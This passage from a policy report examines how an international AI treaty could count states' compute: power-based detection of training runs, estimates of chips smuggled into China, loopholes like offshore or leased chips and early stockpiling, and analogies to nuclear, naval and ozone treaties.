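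Both tests used one chip, but a treaty would have to cover data centres with hundreds of thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter on a whole data centre. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not hide them, and at least 87% of runs over a day when the operator used the most effective of eight hiding methods. In small experiments, that method also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. No one has yet repeated the test with measurements from a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar power pattern can cause false alarms.

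Detecting that training took place doesn't reveal its size, which is what the training-run measure needs. Power is a poor guide to size because the energy that each operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a power reading would fail to rule out:

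- With the power reading alone, the limit is 116% of everything the machine could do in its declared number format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.
- In one schedule that they tested, an operator could hide at least 41%.
- If inspectors can also repeat the declared work and place other restrictions on the operator, the limit falls to 5.9%.

Even 5.9% is a lot of compute at a large site. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is 4.5 × 10^25, about twice the estimate for GPT-4. If the result for A100s holds for newer chips, power readings could help inspectors rule out a secret training run as large as Grok 4's, but not a smaller run that could still be dangerous.

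Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent checks: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think each check could eventually work on its own and that the combination would be hard to evade. But they expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

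### How many chips reach China without a record?

Inspectors can count chips more easily than computations, provided they know the chips exist. The best-documented gap in that knowledge is smuggling into China. Epoch AI calculated the amount smuggled in two ways, starting once from where the chips left the legal market and once from where buyers found them.

| | Diversion | Resale |
|---|---|---|
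| Evidence | Indictments and press investigations | Press reports on dealers in China |
| Calculation | Alleged chips, less those that probably never arrived, divided by the share of smuggling that comes to light | Number of dealers times sales per dealer, divided by the share of smuggled chips that dealers handle |
| Median | 530,000 H100e | 700,000 H100e |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

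Epoch's median estimate of China's smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, more than half of China's computing power would have been smuggled.

The weakest number in the calculation is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median guess is about 25%, based partly on comparison with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its report gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. With the rest of the diversion estimate unchanged, a rate of 10% would raise the median to about 1.3 million H100e, and a rate of 80% would lower it to about 170,000. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could therefore account for almost the whole range of the diversion estimate.

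Two cases make up nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100e covered by public allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, although the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. If investigators had missed the Supermicro case, the known total would have been half as large. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

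The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is right, because each range spans about a factor of ten and they would have overlapped unless one was badly wrong. The estimates also share some cases and rely on much of the same reporting. The combined range is narrower than either one partly because Epoch averaged the simulated results.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS's median for 2024 was around 140,000 chips, against 169,000 in Epoch's study, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. These estimates don't independently confirm Epoch's, because ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of its method for the resale calculation.

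### Malaysia's missing exports

Trade records provide more independent evidence. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting $0.6 billion of servers to China, although both should have recorded the same shipments. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

China's figure could be the more accurate one because selling restricted chips is legal there, so importers have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or roughly 30% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

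Customs offices often classify the same machines differently, so the gap isn't proof. Companies also assemble servers in Malaysia. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese company Wiwynn makes server racks and motherboards there, and a new Supermicro factory can ship up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of China's imports could be ordinary Malaysian products. That would explain why China recorded the imports, but not why Malaysia didn't record the exports.

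Searching individual records finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. A treaty body that relied on such records could prove that smuggling occurred but could not estimate its scale.

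### Following chips from the factory

Smuggling chips out of a country leaves fewer there than were imported. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia counted the equipment in Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count couldn't show where the other 50,000 were. In Epoch's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China.

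Baker and colleagues would make such counts routine by tracking a random sample of chips from factory to destruction. An inspector would pick serial numbers from the maker's list and ask each owner to produce those chips. If 37% of the chips are missing, as in Megaspeed's case, asking for five at random gives a 90% chance of finding a gap. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 230 for the same chance. To detect chip smuggling to China, inspections would have to take place mainly in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries along the route, so those countries would also have to join the treaty or at least cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington had already asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrives there (Fortune, 2025).

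Tracking works best for new chips, because a few companies make almost all of them and could register each one. To find older chips, inspectors could search satellite images for large buildings with heavy cooling, ask data-centre suppliers for their records, compare electricity use with the number of declared chips, and visit suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images, supplier records and site visits as supplements, because a careful state could evade them. But evading them would involve more people and companies, any of whom might reveal it.

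### Chips that count elsewhere, or hardly at all

A state can also legally lower its counted stock by keeping chips abroad. ChinaTalk's total for China exceeds what Chinese companies own, including smuggled chips, by about 1.1 million H100e, which suggests that they rent that much in other countries. They also build data centres abroad, and TrendForce reports that Alibaba's cloud business opened its third in Malaysia in July 2025. Under a rule based on location, none of these chips would count as China's. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers, and a treaty body would have the same problem.

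Chip designers can help buyers stay below a limit, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. If a treaty counted only chips above a certain speed, manufacturers would have a reason to make large numbers of chips just below it. Counting all AI chips in H100e removes that incentive, since a million H20s would count as 150,000 H100e instead of zero. This measure would still undercount chips with a low rated speed and a lot of memory, which can be good at running trained models. A treaty could correct this by adding a second figure for memory.

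A state could also understate its installed chips by declaring working ones retired, but this would hide only a small share of its stock if its purchases were growing quickly. Suppose chips last six years and the state claims they last three. Chips older than three years would make up only about 6% of its stock if its purchases had grown 2.5-fold a year, but half if its purchases had been flat for six years. Inspectors could watch retired chips being destroyed or, if the chips were sold abroad, ask for proof that the buyer has registered them.

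### Buying before the count begins

A state can easily shift annual additions from one year to another. Suppose a treaty counts additions from 2028 and a state plans to buy 1 million H100e in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029. If it buys all 3 million in 2027, it reports no additions for the next two years, although it has more chips than planned for most of that time. Chips bought early may sit unused until a building is ready, and later models will be better value, but a state facing heavy treaty duties might still buy early.

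Buyers have rushed to import chips ahead of American export rules. In March 2025, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware links the increase to purchases ahead of the American AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. According to an analysis of Taiwanese data relayed in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Chinese buyers also rushed to import chips before the H20 licence rule.

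Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and TrendForce says some chips may have been going on to China. The customs figures could therefore reflect stockpiling, ordinary growth or smuggling. A treaty body would learn more if every state declared its stock when the treaty began and inspectors checked the declaration. The body could then count additions from a date before negotiations started, or average them over three years, so that states would gain little by buying early.

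If the treaty defined yearly chip additions as purchases, a country could lower its figure by leasing chips instead. A company that leased 100,000 H100e from a foreign owner would add nothing to its country's total, even if the chips were in its own building. The treaty could fix this by counting chips when they enter service in a country, whoever owns them.

Importing parts causes a similar problem for totals based on customs data. A country that imports bare processors and assembles the servers itself can appear to add few AI servers, and Malaysia already has the factories to do this. Huawei likewise built Ascend 910Bs from components made by TSMC. Inspectors could avoid most of this problem by counting processors when they leave the chip factory instead of servers when they cross a border. They would need sales records from TSMC and the few other companies that can make advanced processors,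 and China would have to give them access to SMIC's records.

### States that claim too much

Some governments will want to report a higher figure, because a large stock of chips suggests technological strength and may attract investors. A treaty that limited each state to a percentage of the chips it held in a base year could strengthen this incentive, because a state that had inflated its starting figure could keep buying while others had to stop.

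Counting announced plans can inflate a country's figures, as it did in the ranking that put the United Arab Emirates second in the world. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, although they had no legal way to buy them. Rated speed can also exaggerate a country's strength. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers may get less performance from those chips than the specifications suggest.

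Exaggeration is easier to catch than concealment. If a state claims a million chips, an inspector can pick any from its list, ask to see them and run a short test to confirm that they work. If a state leaves chips off the list, inspectors have to find them without its help.

For each measure, the table gives the distortion that would probably cost a state the least. The errors listed for chips are those of today's public estimates, which are made without inspections.

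| Measure | Cheapest distortion | Best check | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Leaving out post-training, or not announcing the model | Itemised accounts from developers, compared with cloud companies' records and interviews with staff | About 30% for an honest report; no reliable limit for a hidden run |
| Installed stock | Leaving smuggled or offshore chips undeclared | Makers' serial numbers and random inspections, including in countries along smuggling routes | For China at the end of 2025, 1.3 to 2.7 million H100e around an estimate of 1.7 million, without rented chips abroad |
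| Annual additions | Buying before the count begins | An inspected opening stock and chip factories' sales records | For China in 2025, 0.8 to 1.9 million H100e around an estimate of 1.05 million |

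## What have treaties and AI rules counted so far?

Treaties on weapons and pollution have classified states by a past achievement, by the installations they hold and by how much they use in a year. These criteria are similar to the three measures of compute. AI rules have also mostly counted compute or chips, but for companies and exporters rather than states.

### An explosion before 1967

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 assigns duties according to whether a state had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article IX, reproduced in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines states that had done so as nuclear-weapon states. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualified. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear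 material. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help other states get nuclear weapons, but the treaty doesn't require them to accept the same inspections. It thus gives a privileged status to the states that created the danger, whereas differentiated duties would place heavier obligations on them.

The cutoff date was 18 months before states began signing the treaty, so no government could rush a test to qualify. But it also permanently excluded states that tested later, unless the definition changed. India, which tested a device in 1974, never joined and could still do so only as a state without nuclear weapons. Changing the definition would take a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

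An AI treaty could similarly single out states whose developers had completed a training run above 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Public estimates suggest the United States would be the only such state. China would keep its lighter duties no matter how large its later runs were. If the status brought privileges instead of duties, a future cutoff date would encourage developers to finish a large run before it.

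The comparison has limits. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run takes place in a building that looks like any other data centre. A fixed line in FLOP would also go out of date as training methods improved.

Negotiators could borrow more from the treaty's attribution rule. Inspections cover nuclear material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A similar rule for AI would count chips that a company owns or rents abroad towards both its home country and the host country. Counting these chips twice would matter little for inspections, but it would distort a treaty that divided a fixed burden among countries.

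### Reactors and the list of 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 imposes the same ban on every member, but it takes effect only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. Each of the 44 belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the IAEA's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

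According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, several governments insisted that the five nuclear-weapon states and three "threshold" states (India, Israel and Pakistan) ratify before the treaty could take effect. Other governments opposed a list that named only those eight or looked arbitrary. The negotiators therefore wrote criteria that the states they needed would meet. One criterion was having reactors, which have a reasonable, if indirect, link to nuclear weapons. Another was membership in the conference by a set date, which fell one day after the conference admitted Israel and several other states. A third, attendance, excluded Yugoslavia, whose legal status was in dispute.

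The test also covered 36 other states, including Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, and it gave every state on the list a veto over the treaty's entry into force. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 178 ratifications, but only 35 from the 44 required states, so the treaty is still not in force. The nine missing states include six of the eight that the test was written to capture. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(8) Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2024) records that one of the six, Russia, ratified the treaty but later revoked its ratification.

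An AI treaty that took effect only once every state with a large stock of AI chips had joined would assure the United States and China that neither would be bound before the other, but either could block it by staying out. Negotiators would also have to choose a minimum stock, because almost every country has some AI chips, whereas many have no nuclear reactor. They could set it to include or exclude almost any state. The IAEA publishes a list of nuclear reactors, but no international body publishes one of AI chips.

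### Tonnage and the treaty cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came closer to limiting installed stock. It capped the total tonnage of each power's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (FCDO, 1924). The five powers also had to abandon their building programmes, except to replace old ships.

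The limits reflected bargaining and existing fleets more than any estimate of danger. Japan accepted a lower limit partly because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty put heavier duties on the strongest navies, which had to scrap ships, but also gave them the highest limits.

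Counting tons instead of ships prevented a navy from replacing small battleships with the same number of huge ones, just as counting in H100e prevents a buyer from hiding computing power in fewer, faster chips. But the delegates still had to decide what a ton included. They could have counted some fraction of a ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, but the Americans objected, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site. The treaty used a "standard displacement" that left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. It also limited the guns on aircraft carriers, so that a country could not add a flight deck to a battleship and count it as a carrier.

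Article XI limited ships outside those two classes to 10,000 tons each, according to the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand. The treaty did not limit how many of these ships a navy could build, so competition moved from the capped classes to cruisers close to 10,000 tons, which became known as treaty cruisers. The first American one was the *Pensacola*. Britain, Japan and the United States did not cap their total cruiser tonnage until the London treaty of 1930, eight years after the first treaty. The London treaty also barred all five powers from starting replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

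A gap of eight years would be a much bigger problem with AI chips. A battleship took years to build and served for decades, so a limit in tons stayed meaningful. The Washington talks lasted about three months. At the pace suggested by shipments in the first half of 2026, the American chip stock would grow by about a third in that time. A cap in H100e would force owners to switch off chips almost immediately, unless negotiators set it well above current holdings or let it rise each year. Chips also do a great deal of civilian work, so limiting them would cost the economy more than limiting battleships did.

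### Ozone-depleting chemicals by the year

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer counts a yearly flow. Its definition of consumption, in the text on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, is

consumption = production + imports − exports.

If an AI treaty counted chips by location, it would use the same formula for a country's annual chip additions. If the formula had left out domestic production, states that manufactured the chemicals would have looked harmless. An AI treaty that counted only imports would similarly miss Huawei's domestically made chips.

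Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first group of controlled chemicals could delay most of its duties for ten years, but it could not go above 0.3 kilograms during the delay. A lighter duty for small buyers of AI chips would also need a ceiling, or a country could use it to catch up with the largest holders.

The protocol also set a starting point for each country's cuts. For developing countries, the starting point for the first group of chemicals was their average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Averaging reduced the effect of a single unusual year, and the 0.3-kilogram limit gave countries little to gain from using more than they needed before the cuts began.

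Later baselines were easier to inflate. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of replacement chemicals, developing countries' baseline was their average consumption in 2009 and 2010, with no limit per person. The parties had agreed on those years in 2007, so every developing country knew that higher consumption in 2009 would mean a higher allowance from 2013. An AI treaty could avoid this by choosing years that had already passed, but a late starter would then complain that the baseline locked in its small share.

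Overall, the protocol has been very successful, and countries have stopped making and using nearly all of the original chemicals. But a count per person would work badly for AI chips. On the estimates for 2025, China added about 0.75 H100e per 1,000 people and the United States about 27, a ratio of 36 to 1, compared with roughly 9 to 1 for the total chips added. Growth at a single Malaysian data centre, at Nusajaya, comes to about 7 H100e per 1,000 Malaysians, more than nine times China's figure. The number of chips needed for a dangerous training run doesn't depend on a country's population, so a figure per person measures fairness rather than danger.

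The yearly flow of ozone-depleting chemicals was also a better guide to harm than yearly additions of AI chips would be. Most of the chemicals eventually leaked into the air, and a tonne did about the same damage wherever it leaked, whereas the harm from an AI chip depends on who uses it and for what.

### Brazil's accumulated emissions

In 1997, during the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed dividing emission cuts among industrialised countries according to how much each had contributed to the rise in global temperature. The calculation would have included emissions from long before the talks, because greenhouse gases keep warming the planet for many years. Of the quantities in this section, contribution to warming comes closest to measuring harm directly.

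Governments didn't adopt Brazil's method. The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries negotiated targets instead, though scientists went on studying the method for years. A country's share under it depended on contestable choices, including when to start counting, which gases to count and whether to include forest clearing.

The starting year would matter much less for chips while sales keep growing this fast. By the rough yearly split used earlier, a treaty that counted chips sold from 2024 onward would leave out only about a tenth of the computing power sold from 2022 to 2025.

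AI models that anyone can download resemble carbon dioxide more closely than chips do. Nobody can take back a released model, and its effects may last much longer than the chips that trained it. A cumulative total of chips or FLOP would not show how long those effects last.

### Thresholds for companies

Rules on AI have so far counted compute for companies, for particular data centres or for exports:

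| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Threshold or limit | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Training compute and cluster speed | 10^26 operations; 10^20 operations per second | Companies | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Developers | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year for the fullest duties | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
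| US diffusion rule, 2025 | Chips exported to each country | About 50,000 advanced chips by default | Exporters | Unenforced, but still on the books in May 2026 |
| US rule on chips for China, 2026 | Shipments of each product | Half of that product's American shipments | Exporters | In effect since January 2026 |
| Draft superintelligence treaty, 2025 | Training compute and cluster size | 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100e | States | Proposal by researchers |

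President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of reports. Developers had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order's thresholds for models and clusters applied only until the department set its own. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was lower, at 10^23 operations, because a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous.

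The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast connections. In 16-bit arithmetic, that takes

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

At 35% utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days, so the two thresholds are roughly consistent. But the order didn't specify a number format, and in 8-bit arithmetic about 50,500 H100s would reach the cluster threshold. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, with 66,000 H100e at the end of 2025, would exceed it only in 8-bit arithmetic. An owner with two neighbouring sites just under the threshold would not have had to report either, despite having nearly twice as many chips as a single reportable site needed. Adding up the reports would therefore not have given the country's installed stock.

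President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Under his own order of June 2026, government agencies will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can volunteer to let the agencies examine those models for 30 days before wider release. This approach does not rely on compute, but the Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

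The EU and California still use training compute as a filter, for the reasons Heim and Koessler give. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, so developers can't stay below its threshold by moving work into post-training. Its most extensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A treaty could also combine compute and wealth, much as climate law considers both contributions and capabilities.

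### A limit for each country

The diffusion rule came closer to scoring states. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 to control exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that most countries outside a group of close allies and a group of barred destinations got a default allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the allocation equals

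790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

That matches the 50,000 advanced chips in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Countries that aligned their export controls and security with American policy could double their limit. Multiplying by the number of bits also removes the ambiguity in the executive order's cluster threshold, because an H100 gets almost the same score in 16-bit arithmetic (989 × 16).

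The allocation covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so a country couldn't avoid it by shifting purchases between those years. Buyers could still rush to import chips before exporters had to comply, and some apparently did. The limit also didn't count chips a country already had. Companies with special American approval had separate allowances, so the limit didn't cap all of a country's purchases.

India and Iceland had the same default limit, although India has thousands of times as many people. An equal limit makes some sense if the aim is to keep each country below the number of chips it would need for a very large training run. But 50,000 H100s could match Grok 4's run in under a year at 35% utilisation. The rule also required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights (the trained internal numbers) of closed models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, according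 to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and stop enforcing it, but a year later it had not completed the legal steps to rescind it. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking their sales against it.

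A newer American rule limits the flow of chips to China relative to the flow to American customers. In Federal Register (2026), the department agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Exporters must certify that their total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of their shipments to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 1 million H200s, Chinese customers could receive at most 500,000, about half as much computing power as China added in 2025.

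Because this limit rises with American purchases, it doesn't become outdated as quickly as a fixed number of chips. But it doesn't keep China's total additions at half of America's, since American companies also buy faster chips that the rule doesn't allow China to buy. Each product has its own limit, so a manufacturer could also add to China's allowance by selling several eligible products. The rule addresses one weakness of H100e by limiting memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its memory) as well as processing performance.

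### Draft treaties with one limit for everyone

The diffusion rule set a chip limit for most countries, but the United States chose the limit, and American law imposed the duties on exporters. As of early October 2026, no publicly known agreement or official proposal based states' treaty duties on their compute.

The most detailed proposals from researchers set the same limits for every state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. It would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24 FLOP. States would have to register every cluster with more than 16 H100e and keep it under monitoring. The executive order's cluster threshold was more than 6,000 times as high.

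Uniform limits like these would still create more work for some states than others. If most chips are in clusters above 16 H100e, the United States would have to register about eight times as many H100e as China, based on the end-of-2025 estimates. Many states with few chips would have little to register. Each state's work would therefore be roughly proportional to its installed stock, and states would not have to agree on a ranking first.
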